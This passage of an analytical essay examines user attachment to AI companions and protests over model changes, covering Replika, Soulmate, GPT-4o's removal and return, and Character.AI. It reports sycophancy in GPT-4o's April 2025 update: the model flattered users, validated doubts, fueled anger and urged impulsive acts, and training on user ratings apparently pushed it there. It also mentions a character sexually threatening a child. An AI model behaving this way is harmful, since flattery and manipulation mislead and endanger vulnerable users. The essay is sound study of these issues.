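Posts that mentioned mental health rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. In the 2026 version, about a fifth of the posts that described the change as the loss of an attachment mentioned mental health. Infobae reports that posts about losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely to mention it as posts without such language. People who write about bereavement naturally use other words for distress too, and no clinician examined anyone. A few of the posts were plainly serious, and the crude measure is no reason to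 dismiss them, but they do not show how many of Replika's two million users became ill.

Money came up more often than mental health. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the update and 321 after it. Those users were threatening to leave, or at least considering it, while still complaining on the forum. Ordinary consumer complaints were part of the protest from the beginning, alongside the grief and often in the same posts. Many of these users had paid for a year in advance and then lost a feature Luka had advertised to them.

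### Experiments on imagined updates

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments because forum posts cannot show what would have happened if Luka had acted differently. They recruited users of various companion apps through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. These users were less devoted than those in the forum samples. In the first experiment, 77% had no subscription, and 55% thought of their companion as a friend.

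The 320 participants who met the criteria imagined that the company had updated their app that day. The researchers told some that the companion had not changed, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. They also told half of each group that they could go back to the pre-update version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, out of 100.

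| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to restore the old companion lowered mourning by about 12 points when the companion had turned cold, but mourning remained far higher than in the groups whose companion was unchanged. In those groups, the option raised mourning slightly, perhaps because it made people suspect that something had happened to their companion.

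The researchers had expected that being able to go back would comfort people who already felt their companion was gone. Their analysis instead suggested that people who could go back were less inclined to see the companion as a different one in the first place. They settled on this explanation after seeing the data. Participants also rated the companion's identity and their own mourning on the same page, so it is hard to tell which judgment came first.

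Luka did not offer users legacy access on the day of the update. For seven weeks, they did not know whether their old companions would return, and some asked for refunds during that time. The experiment is better evidence for offering legacy access from the start than for how well Luka's late offer worked.

In another experiment, with 302 participants, some imagined improvements to their companion. One group imagined that it had become much better at understanding language. Another imagined that it could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. Expected mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 with better language and 40 when the companion also loved other people.

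So a more capable companion can still feel like a loss. This is evidence against the idea that people resist a replacement only when it is less capable, but not against the idea that they resist only when it is worse for their purposes. Most people would consider a companion that loves 600 other people a worse partner, and a user could object to that on the first day, before forming a long attachment.

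### What the evidence leaves out

All of the forum evidence comes from people who were still interested enough to post. The 3,784 accounts equal about 0.2% of Replika's two million users, and the number of posts grew so much after the update that the group posting may have changed too. The totals would be the same if nobody's mood had changed and the earlier posters had kept writing 93 posts a day, 23 of them negative, while other people added 281 a day, 42% of them negative. Some regular posters surely became unhappier, but measuring how many would require following the same accounts across the update.

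The surveys don't include people who had left Replika before February, so the strong bonds they recorded could have formed through use, or could appear because less attached users had already left. De Freitas and colleagues found that lifetime subscribers and users in romantic relationships with their Replika felt closer to it than other users did, but this is consistent with both explanations.

De Freitas acknowledges the problem. He told the Harvard Gazette that his team doesn't know how much of the effect comes from differences between individuals, such as having fewer offline friends, and that he suspects both these differences and the apps' design contribute. He expects the average person to react in the same direction but less strongly. The experiments on Prolific partly support him, since people with weaker ties to their companions also expected to mourn a companion that turned cold.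 But they too had chosen to use a companion app, so the result only partly resolves the problem.

The data also end too early to show the restoration's effect. The manuscript's posts end on February 28, and the 30 days after the update in the 2026 version end in early March. Luka made its offer on March 24. These studies therefore cannot show whether the protest then collapsed, which would have been useful evidence about what people wanted.

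### When the whole companion disappears

Later in 2023, the developer of Soulmate, another companion app, shut it down entirely. Soulmate's users, unlike Replika's, had warning. The communication researcher Jaime Banks saw them discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. She then asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown.

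Most users described the closure as a death, either literally or metaphorically. They knew they had been talking to a program, but Banks summed up their responses as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Many faced the end together with their companion, and most coped by saving what they could of its persona to recreate it on another platform.

The Soulmate users looked for substitutes at once, but they wanted to bring their particular companion with them rather than start over with a new one. If the personality survives the move, attached users may not find a rival a poor substitute, and the rival can compete for them as well as for users who only like a certain behavior. Banks's study doesn't show how well the copies worked or how long people kept them. Its 58 participants volunteered from a forum and were probably among the more devoted users, since people who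 deleted the app without much regret had little reason to answer.

Their grief also shows that advance notice doesn't prevent distress. Notice may reduce it, but Banks had no comparison group that lost a companion without warning. Because the app was closing for everybody, users couldn't win anything back by protesting.

### Did its users lock Luka in?

After seven weeks of protest, Luka restored erotic role-play for existing users, though it had removed the feature on grounds of safety and ethics. This looks much like product lock-in. The circumstances also fit the theory in the previous section, because romance was central to the paid tier. If all 250,000 subscribers had paid the annual price, Luka would have earned about $17.5 million a year from them. Losing even a third of that would seriously hurt a small company, and the surge in talk of refunds was a sign that this could happen.

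Neither Luka nor the researchers have reported how many subscribers canceled in February and March, and no internal forecast has become public. Luka may have restored the old companions because it expected many cancellations, because people were suffering and the fix was easy, or because Kuyda concluded that the update had been handled badly. More than one of these motives may have applied, and any of them would have led to the same announcement.

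The cutoff date is better evidence of Luka's motives than the reversal. Luka restored erotic role-play in Replika for existing users, who could say they had lost something, but not for newcomers. If it had only wanted subscription revenue, it would have had reason to sell the feature to newcomers too, since it had earlier advertised for such customers. The cutoff fits the view that Luka felt bound to its existing users, by their money or their distress, and did not want the behavior in its main product for anyone else. It fits less well with the idea that Luka had simply changed its mind about adult content.

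An arrangement like this also ends eventually, because no one new can join the group. If 95% of its members stayed each month, as in the invented example in the previous section, half would be gone after 14 months, leaving the developer with fewer and fewer users who have a claim to the old behavior. Only Luka could say how fast its group actually shrank and how many members chose the old companion when they could have it.

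## How GPT-4o gained its devoted users, May 2024 to July 2025

Before OpenAI released its own chatbot, it saw how attached people could become to one, because Replika used its language models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of them recalled an internal argument about Replika users who said online that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

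By the summer of 2025, some users were wearing wedding rings to mark their relationship with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022 and had not designed as a companion.

### 451 days as the default

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 13, 2024, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. This was the longest run of any default model in Wu's comparison, which excludes the original ChatGPT model. Anyone who signed up during that time and did not choose a model talked to GPT-4o.

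OpenAI kept adjusting how ChatGPT talked. Its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, had over the years turned it from cautious and robotic into something more like a warm friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that ChatGPT also showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of which ones they preferred. Internally, OpenAI called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

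People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on users' choices were not much better at science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two models' answers and pick the better one. After that success, engineers kept relying on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that doing so too much could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on it described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump".

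In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI wrote in May that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

### The April 2025 update

The update that OpenAI withdrew that April combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, improved memory of earlier conversations and more recent information. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weight of any reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of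 the flattery came from the ratings.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on automated tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the experts who talk to each new model before its release thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go by the favorable test results rather than these impressions.

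OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did little to announce it. Users noticed at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another complained on OpenAI's user forum that the chatbot was manipulating people by calling them brilliant and even divine. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

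In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In its second, it said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback. That might catch some problems sooner, but people who volunteer to test ChatGPT probably like it more than the average user does, and more still than people who have quit.

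### How much return rates counted

OpenAI's accounts do not include the A/B test's results on how often people came back. The available information on this comes from newspaper reporting, much of it based on unnamed employees.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial because researchers were used to judging a system by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers had built many versions of the April update and A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

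The Model Behavior team objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI doesn't count the Slack discussion as part of the testing.

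Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that performance metrics won out. Their reporting makes it likely that return rates helped the case for HH, but not that they decided it, because users' ratings also favored HH. They do not report how much more often people came back. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Many users may return for that reason, but return rates also count people who come back because they enjoy the flattery.

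### What this shows about training lock-in

The April update is the best documented case of current users' feedback changing a chatbot's behavior, but OpenAI has not said whose ratings it used. OpenAI could test for training lock-in by training one reward model on ratings from people who later quit and another on ratings from people who stayed, then comparing the two. It has not published such a comparison.

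The LM Arena result suggests that selection may not have been necessary for people to prefer the model trained on users' choices. The site's visitors also preferred it, and they were not limited to people who had kept using ChatGPT, although many of them probably used it.

HH was also available too briefly to change who used ChatGPT. Such a change is more plausible over the eleven months before it, because each round of side-by-side comparisons came from people who were still using ChatGPT after the previous changes. Over several updates, this could have made the model steadily warmer and its users steadily fonder of warmth. Whether it did depends on who left during those months and why, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

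Some flattery survived the rollback for a reason unrelated to demand. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a late-March version known internally as GG. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. But GG was also better than its predecessors at math, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a model that OpenAI considered too flattering. Someone who saw only that the flattery had persisted could easily mistake this for lock-in.

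OpenAI later told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback did not become too powerful. It also made GPT-5 less agreeable, so the company could still train against what users rewarded. But in October 2025 Turley told employees that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, under pressure from Google, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Both messages show that OpenAI still had a commercial reason to give users' preferences more weight again, though neither shows that it had lost control of its training.

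### Why few people defended the April version

Neither OpenAI nor the newspapers describe a campaign to bring HH back. Some people may have missed HH, but Wu's collection of protest posts can't be used to estimate how many because it begins in August 2025.

Most users had HH for four or five days, which is very little time to grow attached to it. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for months had a relationship with the chatbot that began before HH and continued after it. The restored version had the same name and much of the same warmth. Users who enjoyed some flattery could still get it, so they had less to protest than Replika's subscribers, who lost a feature they had paid for.

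OpenAI was also giving in to complaints, but its most vocal users wanted HH gone, whereas the most vocal Replika users had wanted the old behavior back. HH may have done so well in the A/B test because the people who complained had different tastes from those in the test, or because people judge a single answer differently from a week of them. As an example of the second, a reporter for Fortune (2025) enjoyed ChatGPT's praise for her outlines until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

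The brief exposure, the complaints and the survival of the older version all made resistance less likely, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered most. It is weak evidence against the idea that people will defend any behavior once they have it. Owners in the mug experiments did resist giving up their mugs, but they hadn't been told that the mugs were defective.

### How many users were attached

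Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users seem to have been strongly attached to it, but that is still a large number of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, or nearly five times the number of paying Replika subscribers in March 2023. Because OpenAI did this analysis after changing the default model, the share may have been higher or lower at GPT-4o's peak. The figure also depends on where OpenAI drew the line between ordinary and heightened attachment.

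OpenAI first studied users' attachment to ChatGPT in the fall of 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. This is consistent with attachment, but people who were already lonely may simply have talked to it more.

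Other figures are based on conversations rather than people. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversation logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. A single user can hold hundreds of such conversations, so sexual role-play was not necessarily the second most common reason people used ChatGPT.

### Companions people sought and companions they drifted into

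Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people in relationships with chatbots. The community opened in December 2024 and had more than 27,000 members by August 2025. The researchers used a language model to classify its 1,506 top-ranked posts. They classified the companion's platform as ChatGPT or OpenAI in 36.7% of the posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika's share is low partly because it has its own forum. Sex was less prominent than in the Replika dispute. The main need was romantic companionship in 23.3% of posts and sexual or intimate connection in 3.2%.

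Only 16.7% of the 1,506 posts explained how the relationship had started: 10.2% described drifting into it, and 6.5% described looking for a companion or for emotional help.

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| **Drifted into it** | **10.2%** |
| Using a chatbot for work or other tasks | 6.6% |
| Looking for entertainment | 1.8% |
| Curiosity | 1.5% |
| **Sought it** | **6.5%** |
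| Looking for a relationship | 2.3% |
| Loneliness | 1.2% |
| Therapeutic support | 1.1% |

*The table leaves out some smaller categories.*

Among the posts that gave an origin, about 61% (roughly 154) described drifting into companionship and 39% (roughly 98) described seeking it. These are shares of popular posts rather than of members. Reclassifying 28 posts from drifting to seeking would produce a tie, and when the researchers repeated the classification with a second language model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately. Members also had a reason to say they had drifted. Many stressed in their introductions that they had never looked for a companion, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues think this helped them come across as rational people who had found love by chance.

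Even so, some of the bonds described in the posts look more like attachment than simple selection, in which people with a fixed wish for a companion find a chatbot that supplies one. One member described working on poetry and creative projects with ChatGPT for months before any romance. Another had opened an account "to see what all the fuss was about" and began by adding emoji and saying please.

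Retention may still have selected for people who were prone to attachment, even among those who came to ChatGPT for work. Some people who sign up for help with a spreadsheet may already enjoy warm replies, while others may find the warmth irritating and leave before they form a bond. Separating this selection from attachment caused by use would require data on people who used ChatGPT for similar work and never became attached, including those who quit.

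The later posts in Wu's study show a similar mix of work and affection. Of the 2,597 posts that defended GPT-4o for its personalized help or its shared history with the user, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship, the strongest overlap between any two reasons. A language model classified these posts too, and all of them came from people who were already protesting.

Users had also put work into these companions. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advised others to tell the chatbot whenever an answer felt too sterile and to praise the ones that felt right, because with enough repetition "it becomes yours". This effort made it harder to switch to another chatbot and left users exposed to OpenAI's adjustments. About a fifth of the posts grouped under coping with model changes and loss concerned a companion whose personality had drifted while the model's name stayed the same. Members advised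 each other to have the chatbot describe its own style in detail, save the description and paste it back in whenever the companion no longer sounded like itself.

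## GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o and OpenAI reverses, August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users and turned ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system", in which a router chose between faster and slower versions. Subscribers could still pick a version of GPT-5 from the menu, but OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and the other older models from it without warning.

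OpenAI removed GPT-4o largely to simplify its menu of models, whereas Luka had set out to remove erotic role-play. Fortune reported that Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess" in a briefing before the launch. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) also reports that OpenAI wanted to make choosing a model simpler for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. But OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to be less agreeable, so users lost GPT-4o's more agreeable manner on the same day as the old menu.

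### Eight days of changes

Complaints filled the r/ChatGPT forum almost immediately. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and "wasn't just a tool for me".

The next day, Altman said in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He said OpenAI would monitor use of the old models when deciding how long to offer them. He also promised to double Plus users' limits on GPT-5 and make it clearer which model was answering. In another post that day, which NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* includes, he wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

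A few days later Altman wrote at length about people's attachment to particular models. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes him as saying that it felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking it for about a year. The mistake he admitted, however, was "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows".

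The rest of the post was about users' long-term good. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* reports that Altman wanted to treat adults like adults, but did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users. He was more worried about subtler cases, in which people thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". He saw no problem if people got good advice and became more satisfied with their lives over the years.

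By that standard, a user's wish to keep a model doesn't settle whether the model is good for them. OpenAI had also acknowledged, in a statement that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It still returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users on Tuesday, August 12, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. TechBriefly reports that Turley called the failure to keep offering it, "at least in the interim", a miss, and that OpenAI would no longer remove older models without warning.

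On August 15 OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and more familiar" because users had found it too reserved and professional. The new version might say "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly acknowledge a user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it said had not increased in its internal tests. These tests improved on April's checks, but outsiders could not verify the result.

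The line between warmth and flattery is partly a matter of taste. Days before the update, Daring Fireball's writer had given "Great question!" as an example of what he liked least about chatbots. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that the warmer version also met a backlash. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more. ChatGPT's users evidently wanted different things, so no single default could have pleased them all.

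The update moved GPT-5 some way back towards GPT-4o, the direction expected from training lock-in. But OpenAI made the change deliberately, in response to public complaints. In its release notes, OpenAI didn't say whose feedback it used, or whether it retrained the model or only rewrote its instructions.

### Five complaints at once

People were angry about at least five things:

| Complaint | What OpenAI did |
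|---|---|
| A companion was gone | Returned GPT-4o to paying users and made GPT-5 warmer |
| Work that relied on older models no longer ran as before | Returned GPT-4o, and let paying users add o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to the menu |
| The router chose badly | Repaired it and promised to show which model was answering |
| Subscribers could send too few messages | Raised the limit for GPT-5's slower "Thinking" version to 3,000 a week on the Plus plan |
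| Users could not choose a model | Restored part of the menu, added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, and promised notice |

Some users grieved for models other than GPT-4o. One Reddit user, quoted by Daring Fireball, mourned GPT-4.5 as "my only friend". OpenAI's reversal did little for this person unless they had the top Pro plan, because the company offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro users, citing a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Another user canceled their subscription because they had lost a workflow that used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-Pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing. They objected that a company could delete all this overnight.

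The router broke on launch day. Altman said it was out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many people were therefore comparing a GPT-4o they knew well with a malfunctioning replacement. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) describes other complaints that answers were shorter and slower and that even Plus subscribers could send fewer prompts. Some users suspected OpenAI of cutting costs.

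Users raised these grievances at the same time, so the reversal is weak evidence about any one of them. GPT-4o's return could satisfy users who missed a companion, needed the model for work or wanted a choice. Within eight days of the launch, OpenAI had also repaired the router, raised the limits and changed GPT-5's personality, so even a sharp fall in protest would not show which change had worked. To find out, OpenAI would have had to repair the router first and wait, or give different remedies to different groups of users and compare cancellations. It had little reason to try this during what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

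### What the #Keep4o posts were about

Lai tried to separate some of these grievances in a study published at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. Lai used X's official search tool to collect the public English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, which yielded 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. About 40% of the posts were replies, nearly half of them to Altman or OpenAI.

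Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories it fitted, if any. Nearly 60% fitted none. About 13% of all posts expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o and about 27% expressed relational attachment, with both figures including the 6% that expressed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Another wrote a farewell to a companion called Hugh and regretted not getting the chance to say goodbye.

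The practical share is probably too high. Only 55 posts (3.7%) described gains in productivity, and one described relying on GPT-4o for decisions. Most of the 192 posts behind the 13% must have come from the "personal relevance" category, for users who felt valued, confident or understood. Many readers would call that attachment. The relational share may be too low. It covers 402 posts, so it must leave out some of the 489 in the largest category, where users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool. Among people using this hashtag, attachment seems to have outweighed work by more than it does in the headline figures.

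The hashtag helps explain the imbalance, because people who were angry about message limits or wanted o3 back had little reason to join a campaign named after GPT-4o. Lai's sample can show what GPT-4o's defenders wrote about, but not how common their complaints were among everyone who disliked the launch.

### Objecting to the loss of a choice

Lai argues that dependence and attachment alone do not explain why private grievances became a collective protest, and proposes psychological reactance as part of the answer. In this theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people who think they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens or removes it. They may refuse to comply, look for a workaround or recruit others to resist. The theory implies that they will resist more strongly when someone openly imposes a restriction than when it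 comes about passively.

Unlike loss aversion, reactance depends on someone taking the choice away. A person who rarely used GPT-4o could feel reactance when OpenAI removed it, but might have felt much less if OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and left GPT-4o available.

To test the idea, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice. Posts scored 0 if they had no such language, 1 if they implied a loss ("without warning"), 2 if they stated it outright ("can't choose") and 3 if they described coercion ("forced"). Lai used other lists to identify language about rights, such as "democracy" and "user control", and relational language, such as "grief", "friend" and "soul".

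| Lost-choice score | Posts | With rights language | With relational language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai summarized the differences as risk ratios (the rate in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference). Posts that scored at least 1 were 1.85 times as likely to contain rights language as posts that scored 0, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68. Posts that scored at least 2 were 2.05 times as likely to contain it as all other posts (1.42 to 2.97). For relational language, the corresponding ratios were 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) and 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), and both intervals include 1.

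Lai concludes that a sense of lost choice turned grievances specifically into demands for rights, rather than simply intensifying grief. The pattern fits reactance, but it depends on very few posts. Only 16 of the 31 most strongly worded posts contained rights language, and without them the association disappears, so Lai calls the jump at the top of the scale suggestive. With the looser definition of lost choice, the intervals for rights and relational language also overlap considerably, which makes the contrast less clear than it first appears.

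Lai designed the word lists to keep lost choice and rights separate, but the coercion examples include "removed without consent" and the rights examples include "consent". Unless the program corrected for this, a post containing that phrase would count as both, and part of the association would come from the overlap. The idea for the test also came from reading the same posts, so testing it on a different set would be fairer.

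The lists flagged only 83 posts as mentioning lost choice in any form, about a tenth of those the human coders identified. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the coders found some mention of it in roughly 670 posts, or 45% of the total, which makes it a more common grievance in the sample than relational attachment as Lai counted it. It also means that the supposedly unaffected comparison group contained nearly 600 posts that mentioned lost choice. The study is therefore better evidence that people objected to losing the choice than that this objection turned their grief into a campaign.

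Wu categorized about 10% of the classifiable posts in a much larger collection as concerning user rights and AI governance, so these demands continued past the first few days.

Lai also noticed that few posts described moving to another service. In Hirschman's terms, users could protest ("voice") but felt they could not leave ("exit"), because they believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Many of Soulmate's users, by contrast, had tried to rebuild their companions on other services. This account is plausible for the people who posted, but they were posting under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o, and someone who had happily moved to Google's Gemini would have had little reason to keep posting there.

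### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared reactions in 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours, August 8 and 9. Over 90% of the posts came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o", so the sample was not limited to posts with the campaign's hashtag.

Naito found that 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%) expressed attachment. The odds were almost six times as high in Japanese (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1). English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI as a company. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the two models' performance.

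Naito attributes the difference to culture. He draws on a theory by the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama that people in East Asian cultures tend to define themselves through their relationships, while people in Western cultures tend to see themselves as independent. But he did not measure how the posters saw themselves, and Japanese and English speakers on X may also differ in age, in what they use ChatGPT for and in how they write about feelings in public.

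The coding may have widened the gap. Naito and a version of GPT-5 classified each post separately, and he settled the 27 disagreements himself. His rule for ambiguous posts was to choose the category with the stronger emotional nuance. Ambiguous emotional tone more often caused disagreement in Japanese, while sarcasm and memes more often did in English. The rule could therefore have put more borderline Japanese posts in the attachment category, though it is unlikely to account for all of a 40-point difference.

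Naito stopped adding posts when they no longer revealed new themes about attachment. This is a reasonable way to identify themes, but it doesn't make the percentages good estimates of how common each theme was. He restricts his findings to the platforms, search terms and days he studied. He also notes that selection effects are likely, that language is not the same as nationality, and that his statistics do not adjust for other differences between the groups.

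He concludes more broadly that there is a "governance window" in which a developer or regulator can still change a chatbot without severe resistance. Once enough users are attached, he argues, even a safety measure feels to them like losing a companion. This resembles product lock-in caused by attachment. His data cover only two days of reactions to one change, so they can't show how resistance grows with use or when a company becomes unable to proceed, even if OpenAI's quick retreat seems to support him.

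Like the Replika forum posts, these samples can't show how most users felt, and they probably include few people who had already left. Neither study recorded how long the posters had used GPT-4o or what they had wanted from it at first, so neither can distinguish selection from attachment. Lai adds that posters may exaggerate grief or outrage for their audience, and that the sample covers only English-language posts on one platform over nine days.

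### What the reversal cost and whom it served

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back quickly because it still had the model. Recreating its personality would have been much harder. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer explained that random factors change a model's personality with every training run. To preserve GPT-4o's character, OpenAI had to keep running GPT-4o itself, which used scarce computing capacity. On August 8 Altman had warned of a "severe capacity challenge" the following week. OpenAI has not said what the reversal cost.

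OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users, who previously had limited access to the model, now needed a $20-a-month subscription to use it. Windows Central objected that this abandoned many vulnerable users.

Luka's cutoff date had excluded new users, but OpenAI gave GPT-4o to anyone with a paid plan, including new subscribers. This choice is better explained by an interest in subscription revenue than by a sense of obligation to existing users, but OpenAI may also have limited access to paying users because chips were scarce.

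The speed of the decision counts against a strong form of product lock-in. Altman announced GPT-4o's return one day after the launch, before OpenAI could have seen a full month of cancellations. OpenAI may have reacted to early cancellation figures or an internal forecast, but it has published neither. Platformer reports that Altman told journalists on August 14 that only "a very small percentage" of people had parasocial relationships, or one-sided emotional bonds, with a model. He also said that revenue from OpenAI's API, through which developers pay to use its models, had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. API revenue is little evidence of how many ChatGPT subscribers were leaving.

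OpenAI also gave up very little. GPT-5 remained the default, and the company had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify the menu, so restoring it did not mean abandoning a stated safety principle. The reversal looks more like a fairly easy correction of a bad launch than a company forced to give in to its users. Paying users did have some influence, since only they got the old model back, and OpenAI had said their usage would help decide how long it stayed. If many users cancelled on August 7 and 8, lock-in would be a better explanation.

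Users sometimes resist a removal even when they get advance notice, which OpenAI now promised. OpenAI had given 30 days' warning that it would retire ChatGPT's older Standard Voice Mode, but on September 9 it said it would keep the mode for the time being because users had told it that Standard Voice was "special to some folks". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after bringing it back.

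## Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors, and removals under legal pressure, 2025–2026

Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025, while adults kept it, and the restriction was still in place a year later. By contrast, Luka took seven weeks to restore part of what it had removed, and OpenAI took five days.

### What minors used Character.AI for

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021. Users could invent a character by giving it a name, a voice, a description and a greeting, then publish it for others to talk to. According to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, more than 20 million users created over 10 million characters. Most features were free, and subscribers got extras such as faster replies. Before the ban, The Decoder reported that people spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the app, nearly as long as on YouTube,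 and that most users were Generation Z or younger.

It is unclear how many were under 18. Dupré wrote in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that the company had consistently declined to give journalists data on its users' ages, but that minors were understood to be a huge part of its user base. Any count based on recorded birth dates would probably be too low. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one.

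Some users had earlier petitioned Character.AI to lift its filter on sexual content, but the company kept it. Children still came across sexual role-play. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a mother who found emails inviting her daughter, who was about to start sixth grade, to "jump back in". In the app, the mother found dozens of conversations, including one in which a character called "Mafia Husband" threatened the girl sexually.

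### A year of lawsuits and smaller changes

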